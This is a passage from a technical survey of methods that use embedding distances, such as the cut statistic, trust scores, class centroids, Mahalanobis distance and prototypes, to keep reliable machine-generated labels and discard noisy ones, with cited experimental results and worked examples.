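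Ranking each label's items separately removes most of the problem, because p is then the same for every item on a list. Lang and colleagues describe a version for pools with known class shares, which takes items from each list in proportion to those shares. For simplicity, they used a single ranking in their own experiments. Their final models got worse when they kept only a small fraction of the labels, and they give class imbalance in the kept set and the smaller amount of data as reasons.

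### The WRENCH experiments

Lang and colleagues ran their main tests on WRENCH, a weak-supervision benchmark in which each dataset comes with ready-made labelling rules. They used seven text datasets and five ways of combining the rules' votes into one label: majority vote, Data Programming, Dawid–Skene, FlyingSquid and MeTaL. They then trained a final classifier on the weak labels, starting from a pretrained language model, either BERT or RoBERTa. This gave 70 combinations.

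The first test compared the accuracy of the kept labels on Yelp reviews, where seven keyword rules and an off-the-shelf sentiment model supplied the votes. One selector ranked the labels by the cut statistic, using BERT embeddings, and the other by the entropy of the combined vote. The labels kept by the cut statistic were more accurate with all five combining methods, and the advantage was especially large for majority vote. Under majority vote, entropy is a poor guide to reliability because a review that matches only one rule gets a unanimous vote, and so has the same low entropy as a review on which five rules agree.

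The entropy in this comparison came from the rules' votes, so the result is weak evidence of how the cut statistic would compare with a trained network's softmax confidence.

For the final classifiers, they first tuned all the other settings with every label included. They then tried keeping 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the labels, and chose the fraction that gave the best accuracy on human-labelled validation data. Selection raised mean test accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in two. The mean gain was 3.65 points, but it varied widely between datasets. Averaging their results over the ten combinations for each dataset gives:

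| Dataset | Task | Mean gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval | relations between terms in web text | 8.9 points |
| TREC | types of question | 6.0 |
| Yelp | sentiment of reviews | 4.5 |
| ChemProt | relations between chemicals and proteins | 3.0 |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 1.8 |
| YouTube | spam comments | 0.7 |
| AGNews | news topics | 0.5 |

On YouTube and AGNews, the classifiers trained on all the labels were already 86% to 96% accurate, which left less to gain.

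Choosing the fraction of labels to keep takes only a small number of human labels. A random validation set of 100 examples gave broadly similar gains to the full validation sets, which averaged more than 2,500 examples. For projects with no validation data, keeping 60% of the labels had the best median gain, at 1.7 points. The number of neighbours, K, mattered less. In one test on TREC, accuracy was between 72% and 77% for every K from 5 to 80, compared with about 67% without selection.

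These training runs compared selection with no selection. Lang and colleagues did not train final classifiers on labels chosen by entropy. The 3.65-point gain therefore shows that discarding suspect labels helps, but not how much of that gain a confidence score would also have achieved.

Their paper includes an indirect comparison with COSINE, a method that trains for several rounds and selects labels by the classifier's own confidence. One round of training on labels chosen by the cut statistic gave higher accuracy than COSINE in 24 of the 70 combinations, with two ties. COSINE had more training data because it also uses items that no rule covers. The cut statistic's clearest advantage was on SemEval, where it beat COSINE by 5 to 17 points in six of the ten combinations.

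### Discarding or relabelling

A label that disagrees with its neighbours could be replaced by their majority label instead of discarded. Lang and colleagues tried this on the Yelp data, relabelling the items with the highest cut statistic, but it largely failed to improve the labels' accuracy.

A two-class example shows how relabelling can fail. The labelling rules are mostly wrong near the boundary between the classes and always right further away. A correctly labelled item near the boundary has mostly mislabelled neighbours, so relabelling it to match them makes its label wrong. The cut statistic drops the item instead, which loses one training example but adds no error.

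Relabelling may work better when the network improves between rounds. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a loop that infers each label from the nearest neighbours in a network's late layers, retrains the network on the inferred labels and repeats. One variant counts only the labels with the smallest training loss, which excludes many wrong labels. The inferred labels can still share errors, and retraining can then reinforce them, as in any other self-training.

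### When a smaller training set is worth it

Selection removes errors, but it also removes data. Lang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting error for two classes. Apart from terms that selection doesn't change, the bound on how far the final classifier falls short of the best possible one is proportional to

1/(1 − α − γ) × 1/√(n × s)

where α is the share of positive labels that are wrong, γ is the share of negative labels that are wrong, n is the number of kept labels and s is the share of the rarer label among them.

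Suppose the two labels are equally common and 20% of each are wrong. Keeping 60% of the labels improves the bound only if the error rate among the kept labels falls below about 11%. If selection also shifts the mix of labels from 50:50 to 90:10, even a kept set with no errors would have a worse bound than the full set.

Neighbours can easily achieve such a reduction if they are accurate. Shubham, Karjol and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data*, give a formula for a simplified selector that keeps a label only if it matches the neighbours' majority. If the majority is right with probability λ in both classes, an error rate of α falls to

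α(1 − λ) / (α(1 − λ) + (1 − α)λ)

When 20% of the labels are wrong and the classes are balanced, checking labels against neighbours that are right 90% of the time reduces the error rate to 2.7% and keeps 74% of the labels, which is an improvement under the bound of Lang and colleagues. If the neighbours are right 60% of the time, the check reduces the error rate to 14% and keeps 56% of the labels, which makes the bound worse. If they are right half the time, the check does not reduce the error rate.

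The formula assumes that whether a label is wrong is independent of whether its neighbours' majority is wrong, and the bound assumes that, within each true class, label errors are unrelated to the features the final classifier uses. Classifiers and keyword rules tend to make the same mistake on similar items, so the real reduction will often be smaller.

Shubham and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the WRENCH study, by training final classifiers on labels chosen by entropy and by the cut statistic. One dataset contained rotated handwritten digits and the other, Tetris, contained shapes that keep their class when they are turned or moved in space. They corrupted labels at random, and both selectors kept 40% of the training set. The cut statistic used the raw input features as its embedding. The table gives final accuracy, with the precision of the kept labels in brackets:

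| Dataset and share of wrong labels | All labels | Entropy | Cut statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 40% | 86.6% | 80.9% (72.6%) | 90.9% (99.7%) |
| Digits, 60% | 79.5% | 69.8% (47.2%) | 83.8% (86.5%) |
| Digits, 80% | 60.3% | 36.6% (21.9%) | 68.9% (35.3%) |
| Tetris, 40% | 88.2% | 33.8% (59.6%) | 57.1% (60.7%) |
| Tetris, 60% | 75.2% | 37.4% (40.3%) | 50.9% (40.5%) |
| Tetris, 80% | 34.5% | 28.6% (20.0%) | 29.6% (20.7%) |

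On the digits, selecting labels with the cut statistic clearly beat selecting them by entropy, and also beat training on all the data. But the digit labels were corrupted at random, which is the most favourable case for a neighbour check because the errors don't cluster. On Tetris, the raw features put unrelated shapes next to each other, so the kept labels were hardly more accurate than a random sample.

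With a better embedding, designed to ignore rotation and position, the cut statistic kept only correct labels on Tetris when 40% of all labels were wrong. But the classifier trained on them reached only 75.7% accuracy, compared with 88.2% from using every label, because keeping a fixed 40% of the examples discarded too much data. Lang and colleagues' procedure, which also tries keeping 100%, would probably have avoided this loss.

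### SETRED: neighbour checks in self-training

Self-training can use the cut statistic as a second filter after confidence. In each round of *SETRED* (Li and Zhou, 2005), the classifier first labels the examples on which it is most confident, in proportion to the class mix of the human-labelled set. SETRED then builds a graph of the human-labelled and newly labelled examples, connecting two examples unless a third is closer to both of them than they are to each other. It adds a new label to the training set only if the label's Z falls in the lowest 10% of the chance distribution, which means below about −1.28. It discards the other labels and doesn't relabel them, to avoid adding new errors.

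The SETRED paper tested this check on ten small tables of data, such as medical records and credit applications, using a nearest-neighbour classifier and human labels for 10% of the training examples. SETRED had a lower average error than plain self-training on nine of the ten datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on six. On ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, plain self-training raised the error from 22.8% to 25.4%, while SETRED lowered it to 19.7%.

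SETRED made the classifier worse on two datasets, both imbalanced. On hepatitis, where 21% of the examples belong to the smaller class, the error rose from 18.6% to 20.8%, while plain self-training lowered it to 15.7%. Li and Zhou suggest that correctly labelled minority examples had too few neighbours of their own class and so failed the test.

Another possible cause is that the formula led the filter to reject most of the majority labels. With the class mix of hepatitis, a majority label can pass the cutoff only if it has at least seven equally distant neighbours that all agree with it. A minority label with seven neighbours passes if three agree. Few examples will have seven neighbours in a dataset with about a dozen human labels. The reported results don't show which class the rejected labels came from.

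Ge, Luo and colleagues (2023) later applied the same filter to language models in *Entailment as Robust Self-Learner*. They trained RoBERTa on its own labels for 2,000 unlabelled examples per task, across four language-understanding tasks. Its average accuracy was 79.8% before self-training, 81.0% after plain self-training and 82.5% after self-training on labels filtered by SETRED score.

Their own method reached 84.6%. It labels each example seven times with random parts of the network switched off, removes the 20% of all these labels that disagree most with their neighbours, and takes a majority vote among each example's remaining labels. This relabels examples without relying on the neighbours' labels and keeps every example. The advantage disappeared on deliberately altered versions of the same tasks, where plain self-training scored 60.8% and the two filtered methods scored 61.5% and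 61.3%.

*A robust self-training algorithm based on relative node graph* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also removes wrong labels from the high-confidence examples before the next training round, but uses a different graph.

### Votes, connected groups and combined scores

Other methods also use nearest neighbours but skip the comparison with chance. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) train a first network on all the labels and find each example's nearest neighbours in that network's output. They then drop the examples whose label differs from the most common label among their neighbours.

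They also proved that, under certain conditions, the neighbours' vote comes close to the best possible classifier. One condition is that the number of neighbours lies between a lower and an upper limit. Shubham and colleagues point out that the upper limit shrinks as the embedding gains dimensions, until no number of neighbours satisfies both limits. If the closest mislabelled examples are 0.5 apart, for instance, ten more dimensions lower the upper limit by a factor of at least 1,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, but the method may still work. In the WRENCH experiments, the cut statistic found better labels using BERT embeddings, which have 768 dimensions.

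SimiFeat, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes its embeddings from a pretrained model instead of training a first network. One version drops every label that differs from the most common label among its neighbours. Another ranks labels by how strongly their neighbours support them, estimates how many labels in each class are wrong, and removes that many from the bottom of the ranking. According to Lang and colleagues, Zhu's team found that embedding-based methods detected wrong labels better than those based on model predictions alone.

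TopoFilter, which Wu and colleagues published in 2020, checks whole groups of examples instead of one neighbourhood at a time. It assumes that correctly labelled examples of a class form a dense cluster and that mislabelled ones lie at its edges or outside it. During training, it repeatedly builds a nearest-neighbour graph from the current embeddings. For each class, it keeps the largest set of examples with that label that are linked to one another through the graph, then removes those whose neighbourhoods contain too many other labels. Training continues on the remaining examples, which should improve the embeddings for the next round. In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) applied TopoFilter to satellite and aerial photographs with artificially corrupted labels, first in the tenth pass through the data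 and then every five passes.

TopoFilter keeps only the largest cluster in each class, which is risky if a class has several distinct forms. If indoor dogs and farmyard dogs form separate clusters, it discards the smaller one, even if every label in that cluster is right.

Checking machine labels only against human-labelled examples prevents a cluster of wrong machine labels from passing because they match each other. *Should Pseudo-Labels Share Mini-Batches with Labeled Examples?* (2026) describes a rule that gives an unlabelled example a class only if two human-labelled members of that class are closer to it, by a set margin, than any human-labelled example of another class. Because the rule requires two members, one mislabelled or odd example is not enough to admit a label. A human label added later can also cause an admitted label to be revoked.

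A selector can also combine the neighbours with the classifier's probabilities. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network that uses the class probabilities and the example's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class to predict whether a classifier's label is right. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the probabilities alone predicted errors better than the neighbours alone, and the combination did better than either. The researchers argue that the probabilities matter most when the classifier is good or when similar examples often belong to different classes.

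### Choosing between two models

Comparing cut statistics can also show which of two models to trust on a particular example. *Safeguarding Mutual Correction in Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Cut Statistics* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses this comparison to adapt an image classifier from one kind of picture to another, such as from product photographs to clip art, without labels for the new pictures. Its method, SafeCut, pairs the classifier with CLIP and trains each model on the other's predictions.

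SafeCut computes a cut statistic for each model on each image, using that model's own embeddings and labels. The score is the weighted share of neighbours that disagree, from 0 to 1, and two images count as neighbours only if each is among the other's nearest. Unlike the score on WRENCH, it doesn't compare disagreement with chance or account for the label's share of the pool, so rare labels lose their advantage. In the earlier table, the rare label with three disagreeing neighbours would score 0.6 and the common label with one would score 0.2, reversing their order.

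The model with the lower score, meaning less disagreement with the neighbours, has more influence on the other one. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the prediction of the model scoring 0.2 gets about 75% of the weight at one of the settings Lee and Lee tested. To check that predictions with lower scores are more accurate, they sorted the images into groups by score and found that accuracy fell almost steadily as the score rose.

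They also replaced the cut statistic with other ways of weighting the models. These are average accuracies on three collections of images:

| How the method weights the two models | Office-31 | Office-Home | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 92.1% | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| Entropy of each model's probabilities | 92.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Cut statistic | 93.2% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| True labels reveal which model is right | 96.0% | 93.3% | 92.7% |

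The cut statistic beat entropy each time, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. This comparison is a fairer test of probabilities than the one on Yelp, because the entropy came from trained networks. But the advantage is small next to the 3 to 7 points that separate the cut statistic from a perfect choice between the models.

Weighting by the cut statistic made a larger difference on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The original classifier was 64% accurate on images from a new hospital, and CLIP was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Mutual training with constant weights raised the classifier's accuracy to 88%, and weighting by the cut statistic raised it to 95%. Lee and Lee compared the cut statistic only with constant weights on this task, so weighting by entropy might have achieved part of the same gain.

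## Measuring how far an example lies from each class

A geometric selector can compare an example with each class as a whole, instead of checking the labels of nearby examples. It can represent each class by its trusted members, its average embedding or the direction in which its embeddings point.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, built such a score from human-labelled examples, such as the classifier's training data. The calculation has two steps:

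1. Remove the sparsest part of each class. For every labelled example, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that holds ten examples of its class. A large radius means that the example lies in a thinly populated region. Drop a fixed share of the class, α, starting with the largest radii.
2. For a new example, measure the distance to the nearest remaining member of the predicted class and to the nearest remaining member of any other class. The trust score is the distance to the other class divided by the distance to the predicted class.

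Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "chicken". If the nearest chicken is at distance 2 and the nearest member of another class is at distance 6, the score is 6/2 = 3, which supports the label. If the nearest chicken is at distance 4 and the nearest dog is at distance 3, the score is 3/4 = 0.75, which counts against the label because the photograph is closer to a dog than to any chicken.

The filter protects the score from bad labelled examples. Suppose someone mislabelled a photograph of a dog as "chicken", and it lies at distance 1 from the second photograph. Without the filter, the distance to the predicted class would be 1 instead of 4, and the score would rise from 0.75 to 3. But the dog photograph lies far from the real chicken photographs, so its radius is large and the filter probably removes it.

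Jiang and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class. A low score means it probably disagrees. How high or low the score must be depends on a margin, γ. If γ is 0.2 and one ignores estimation error, a score above 1.25 implies agreement and a score below 0.8 implies disagreement. The theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

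A label can agree with the best classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of the photographs in some region show chickens and 40% show dogs, the best classifier always predicts "chicken" there and is wrong 40% of the time. All of those wrong predictions could still have high trust scores.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions:

- Most examples of each class lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the embedding, and the share of stray points is smaller than the share that the filter removes.
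- The density of each class changes smoothly near the edge of its dense region, and that region is nowhere too thin.
- When a point is closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another, by more than the margin, the closer class is the more probable one.

The last assumption states that relative distance reveals the more probable class, so the theorem can't be evidence that it does. The proof does show that a finite sample is enough to estimate the distances, and that the error depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the dimension of the embedding. The sample may still have to be huge, because halving one term of the error bound on a five-dimensional surface takes 1,024 times as many examples.

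### How the trust score did in tests

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues compared the trust score with the classifier's own confidence on five small tabular datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each. They computed the trust score from half of the data and ranked the other half by each measure. The trust score gave higher precision on every dataset, both for finding right labels and for finding wrong ones.

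The trust score's lead over confidence depended on the classifier. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the trust score stayed ahead, but its lead shrank as the neural network trained for longer and became more accurate.

On larger image collections, the advantage of distance mostly disappeared. They measured distances in the late layers of networks that were between 93.6% and 99.1% accurate on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images, and in one version compressed the embeddings to 20 dimensions. The trust score was little or no better than confidence, and the choice of layer made little difference. On CIFAR-100, where the network was 70.5% accurate, they called the result essentially negative, so a weak classifier doesn't guarantee that distance will beat confidence.

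Later tests were less favourable to the trust score, even on tabular data. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) compared it with softmax confidence on many more datasets from the same public repository. In one group of 13, which included mammogram records, gene sequences and particle-physics measurements, the trust score did worse on 11 and better on two. Jiang and colleagues' five datasets were probably too few to show how the two scores compare on tabular data in general.

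*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested the trust score and eight other scores on six collections of medical images. None of them consistently beat softmax confidence. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) suggests that the trust score is weak on images because distances between nearby points become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces.

### Nearest-centroid labels

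A simpler way to represent a class is to average its embeddings. This average, called the centroid or prototype, is less sensitive to one odd example than the nearest member is, and using it doesn't require searching the labelled data.

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, used centroids to adapt a classifier to a new kind of picture without any human labels for it. Their method, SHOT, keeps the classifier's final layer fixed and retrains the earlier layers on pseudo-labels. To produce the labels, it first computes a centroid for every class from the whole pool:

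centroid of class k = Σ p_k(x) × z(x) / Σ p_k(x)

Here z(x) is the embedding of image x, p_k(x) is the softmax probability of class k, and the sums run over all images. SHOT then gives each image the label of the nearest centroid by cosine distance. This distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it ignores their lengths. SHOT then recomputes the centroids from the new labels and assigns the labels again. Liang and colleagues found that one update was enough.

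Suppose a classifier that learned from photographs now has to label four drawings, two of chickens and two of dogs. The logit for "chicken" is the first number of the embedding and the logit for "dog" is the second. The formula puts the chicken centroid at (4.4, 2.0) and the dog centroid at (3.1, 3.4), which gives:

| Drawing | Embedding | Probability of "chicken" | Distance to chicken centroid | Distance to dog centroid |
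|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | (5, 1) | 0.98 | 0.025 | 0.193 |
| Chicken | (5, 2) | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Dog | (3, 2.5) | 0.62 | 0.037 | 0.009 |
| Dog | (3, 4) | 0.27 | 0.126 | 0.005 |

The classifier labels the third drawing "chicken", but the drawing lies much closer to the dog centroid, so SHOT changes its label to "dog". The classifier's boundary worked for photographs but is misplaced for drawings. SHOT computes the centroids from the drawings, so they shift with the data.

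They also reflect the classifier's mistakes. The true average of the two chickens is (5, 1.5), but the dogs' share of the "chicken" probability has pulled the centroid towards the dogs. If the classifier had confidently labelled many more dogs "chicken", the chicken centroid would lie among the dogs and make their wrong labels look correct. *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) likewise warns that noise easily disturbs labels taken directly from centroids.

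### Requiring a clear winner

SHOT labels every image, including those that lie almost halfway between two centroids. Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Pseudo-Labeling for Black-Box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, added a test that the nearest centroid must be clearly closer than the runner-up:

margin = (distance to second-nearest centroid − distance to nearest centroid) / distance to nearest centroid

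With distances of 0.20 and 0.30, the margin is 0.5, which passes their cutoff of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the dataset. With distances of 0.20 and 0.23, the margin is 0.15, which fails both. When the nearest centroid belongs to the predicted class, the margin equals the trust score minus 1, if the trust score is computed with centroids instead of nearest members. A cutoff of 0.3 then requires a trust score above 1.3.

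The label must also match the classifier's own. The third drawing has a large margin, about 3, but the classifier labeled it "chicken", so it would fail this test. SHOT would have given it the right label. Requiring agreement loses that correction but protects against wrong centroids.

Their full method reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, 71.4% and 78.6% on three image collections, 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points above the best earlier method in their comparison. It also used a softmax cutoff in the first round and a check that each image resembles enough others with the same label, so the gain can't be credited to the margin alone. On one adaptation task, they varied only the margin's cutoff. Accuracy first rose with the cutoff and then fell, and they attribute the fall to the stricter rule discarding good labels along with bad ones. They also warn that an uneven class mix among the kept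 labels biases the model towards the majority classes.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but the members of a class usually vary more in some directions than in others. Dogs may differ greatly in size and hardly at all in the number of legs, so an unusual leg count should weigh more than an unusual size. Mahalanobis distance makes this correction:

d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

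Here μ_k is the centroid of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the embedding varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. Its inverse shrinks distances along directions where the class is spread out and stretches them where it is narrow.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One example differs from the centroid by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Both are 1.41 away in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the second example's numbers deviate in opposite directions. Rescaling each number separately would not distinguish the examples, since in both of them each number is one standard deviation from its average.

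The covariance matrix is hard to estimate, however. For a 512-dimensional embedding, it has 131,328 distinct entries, far more than a few hundred examples can determine. The usual detector therefore assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix and estimates it from their pooled examples.

*Integrating Semi-Supervised and Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses ordinary and Mahalanobis distance to cross-check pixel labels. If the same class is nearest by both distances, the method changes a suspect label to that class. Otherwise, a person labels the pixel.

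### Why a confident label can lie far from its class

Mahalanobis distance also shows exactly what the softmax leaves out. Suppose every class is a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance matrix, and all classes are equally common. The probability of class k is then

p_k = exp(−d_k²/2) / (exp(−d_1²/2) + … + exp(−d_n²/2))

This is a softmax whose logits are −d_k²/2. Expanding the squares gives a term, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, that is the same for every class and so cancels. The remaining logits are weighted sums of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, which is what a network's final layer computes. So even an ideal final layer depends only on the differences between the squared distances.

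Take two images with two-dimensional embeddings:

| | Squared distance to "chicken" | Squared distance to "dog" | Confidence in "chicken" | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chicken | 4 | 14 | 0.993 | 1.87 |
| Photograph of a teapot | 100 | 110 | 0.993 | 1.05 |

The two images have the same softmax confidence, but about 14% of real chickens lie at least as far from the centroid as the first image, and practically none lie as far as the teapot. The trust score's ratio partly reflects this difference, because it approaches 1 as an example moves away from all the classes. The distance to the predicted class measures it directly.

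Under the same assumptions, if every item in the pool belongs to one of the classes, p_k is exactly the chance that label k is right, and distance adds nothing to it. Distance can still help if the classifier's probabilities are wrong, for instance because it overfitted or the pool differs from its training data. But most of the benefit should come from pools that contain items from none of the classes.

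An experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) fits this reasoning. It used a network trained to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where every test image belongs to one of the ten classes. The distance score used centroids computed from 931 correctly classified images, with each embedding number rescaled by its own standard deviation. This score was cruder than Mahalanobis distance because it ignored correlations, and it did not compare the predicted class with the others. The AUC for separating right labels from wrong ones was 0.822 for the distance score and 0.923 for softmax confidence.

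| Score | Wrong labels among the best 5,000 | Coverage at a 5% error target |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8 | 84.8% |
| Distance to the predicted class's centroid | 48 | 62.0% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 34 | 80.6% |

Gogulapati set the cutoff for the coverage figures using 1,000 human-labelled images. With only 250, neither distance-based score could meet the 5% target with the required certainty, while confidence still kept 71% of the labels.

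The combined score did worse than confidence alone, even though it could have matched it by ignoring distance. Gogulapati suggests this happened because most confidence values are close to 1, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. That difference still helps to rank labels, but an ordinary fluctuation in distance can outweigh it in a simple weighted sum. The experiment covers one training run, so the exact figures could change, but the gap between distance and confidence was far larger than chance differences in the test images would produce.

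Distances between softmax outputs can't recover the missing information. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, average the probability vectors of the correct predictions for each class and measure how far a new vector lies from that average. The teapot and the typical chicken have the same probabilities, so they would lie the same distance from each class's average.

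This score mostly measures confidence. On handwritten digits, the class averages lay 1.37 to 1.40 apart, close to the maximum of 1.41, so each was nearly a vector with 1 for its class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.90, the distance from such a vector is 0.105 if the other classes share the remaining probability equally and 0.141 if one other class has all of it. Like CoVar, the score favors both high confidence and an even spread of the remaining probability.

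Sikar and colleagues set each class's cutoff at the distance of the closest wrong prediction. This excludes every known error, but a single wrong prediction very close to the class is enough to make the cutoff reject most of its examples.

### Alignment with a class's main direction

Classifiers often separate classes by the direction of their embeddings more than by their position, because each logit is a weighted sum. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore compare an example with the main direction of its class. They designed the method to clean datasets that already have labels:

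1. For each class, take the embeddings z of all examples with that label and add up the matrices z zᵀ.
2. Find the matrix's first eigenvector, u. This is the direction of length 1 along which the class's embeddings have the largest total squared component.
3. Give each example the score (u · z)², its squared component along that direction.
4. Fit two bell curves to the scores of the class and keep the examples that probably belong to the higher one.

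The last step replaces a cutoff chosen by hand, and the method doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong. The method also avoids the classifier's final layer. Kim and colleagues argue that wrong labels corrupt that layer, which makes the loss values computed from it a biased way to identify those labels. They report that their method has better detection and higher final accuracy than both TopoFilter, which selects labels using connected groups of neighbours, and methods that keep the labels with the smallest loss.

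The wrong labels also influence u, because the sum includes them. Zou and Xia (2026), in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, calculated the effect for two classes whose average embeddings have length 1 and lie at an angle θ. If τ is the number of wrong labels per right one, the average score of the right labels exceeds that of the wrong ones by

(1 − τ) sin²θ / √((1 − τ)² + 4τ cos²θ)

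| Angle between the classes | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

When the classes point in perpendicular directions, wrong labels don't affect the average gap as long as they are a minority. When the classes are similar, the gap is small to begin with and nearly vanishes once 40% of the labels are wrong. Classifiers are also most likely to confuse similar classes, so FINE is weakest where machine labels are most likely to be wrong.

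FINE also scores an example only against its own label, so it misses cases where an embedding labelled "dog" aligns well with the main direction of "dog" but even better with that of "cat". Zou and Xia's method, REFINE, uses a direction along which the labelled class is strong and the other classes are weak, and keeps an example only if it aligns better with its own class than with any other. In their two-class model, the gap then no longer depends on the share of wrong labels.

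The score also grows with the length of the embedding. If u is (1, 0), the chicken photograph at (2, 1) scores 4, while the far-away input at (20, 10) scores 400. FINE would rate the far-away input as much more reliable, the same failure that softmax confidence has. Scaling all embeddings to the same length first fixes this, but discards the information that the input was far away.

### Prototype selectors for newer models

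Prototypes suit models such as CLIP, which already label images by comparing embeddings. Ali, Arora and Khan (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Pseudo-Labeling with Neighborhood-Aware Consistency for Unsupervised Adaptation*, adapted CLIP to new image collections without human labels. Their filter builds a prototype for each class by averaging the embeddings of the images with that pseudo-label, giving more weight to confidently labeled images. It keeps an image's label if the image is more similar to its own class's prototype than it is, on average, to three images from other classes. In one version, those three images come from the class that CLIP ranked second.

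This test is lenient because averages are easier to resemble than individual images. If the images in a class have a cosine similarity of 0.49 with one another, each has a similarity of about 0.70 with the average of many of them. The filter then rejects a label only if the image's similarity to the three images from other classes reaches 0.70.

Even so, filtering helped. Averaged over six image collections, accuracy was 66.2% for the original CLIP, 73.2% after training on all pseudo-labels, and between 77.1% and 77.7% after training on the filtered ones, depending on the method for choosing the three images. About half of the gain from filtering came from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to between 73.9% and 76.7%. Filtering added an average of 2.0 to 2.3 points on the other five collections. On photographs of pets and everyday objects, where accuracy was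 already above 90%, it changed accuracy by about half a point or less.

Those gains are relative to using no filter. Ali and colleagues also found that the prototype filter did better on EuroSAT than a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.95. But a cutoff that works for a classifier trained on human-labelled data is a weak baseline for CLIP, because CLIP's confidence depends on how one scales its similarities. A fairer test would tune the cutoff to keep as many labels as the prototype filter does.

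Other recent methods combine a prototype with softmax confidence. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) accepts a label only if its confidence and its cosine similarity to the class prototype both reach a cutoff. The prototypes come from human-labelled examples, so wrong machine labels can't distort them. Adding the similarity test can only reduce coverage, so it is worthwhile only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones.

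*Adapting Medical Vision Foundation Models for Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (Yang, Marcus and Sotiras, 2025) applies a similar rule to whole medical scans. Its method adds an unlabelled scan to the training set if the model is confident about it and its embedding lies close to those of human-labelled scans. Closeness suggests that the model has already learned part of what the scan contains, so training on it may add little, as with the confident clear-sky photographs in the sky benchmark. The method beat other ways of choosing scans for annotation on five tasks, but it also chose which scans people should label, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

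*SPRINT* (2026), a method for tabular data, gives each example the label of its nearest prototype instead of using a softmax. For each new class, it keeps the same number of closest examples, however rare the class is. If that number is 100 and the pool holds only 40 members of the class, at least 60 of the 100 kept labels are wrong.

Selecting labels by distance can also do worse than selecting them at random. *DP-DGAD* (2025), a method for spotting anomalies in networks that change over time, selects pseudo-labels with low entropy. Two alternatives that selected by Euclidean distance performed 35% to 55% worse than this entropy rule, and often worse than random selection. Fixed probability cutoffs performed 15% to 25% worse. Both distance rules were simple and, unlike the trust score and the margin test, did not compare an example's distance to one class with its distance to another.

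## How the choice of embedding decides whether distance works

Distance is informative only if the embedding separates the classes in question. Networks learn embeddings for the task they are trained on, often from imperfect labels, so the same distance-based selector can work well with one embedding and fail with another on the same data.

### Embeddings that fit the task

Lang and colleagues tested this by changing only the embedding behind the cut statistic. They always took the labels from a majority vote of the labelling rules and used generic BERT as the final classifier. On a collection of biomedical abstracts, training on all the labels gave a test F1 of 58.2. Selecting labels with generic BERT embeddings raised it to 59.6, and selecting them with BioBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical text, raised it to 61.1. The specialist embedding about doubled the gain from selection,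 though the scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points across training runs.

The difference was larger for film reviews. Accuracy was 78.3% with all the labels, 81.9% after selection with generic BERT, and 87.2% after selection with a BERT already trained on human sentiment labels from another dataset. A model like that could also label the reviews itself, so this result partly measures the value of the extra human labels.

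A suitable embedding doesn't have to come from a large network. On a table of census records, Lang and colleagues used the 13 hand-made columns as the embedding, and selection raised the final F1 by 2 to 9 points for all five ways of combining the rules.

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, compared eight embeddings of the same photographs. Their method, SimiFeat, flags labels that the ten nearest neighbours don't support. The table shows how often an image and its ten nearest neighbours all truly belong to one class, and the F1 for finding the labels that crowd workers got wrong (about 16% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100):

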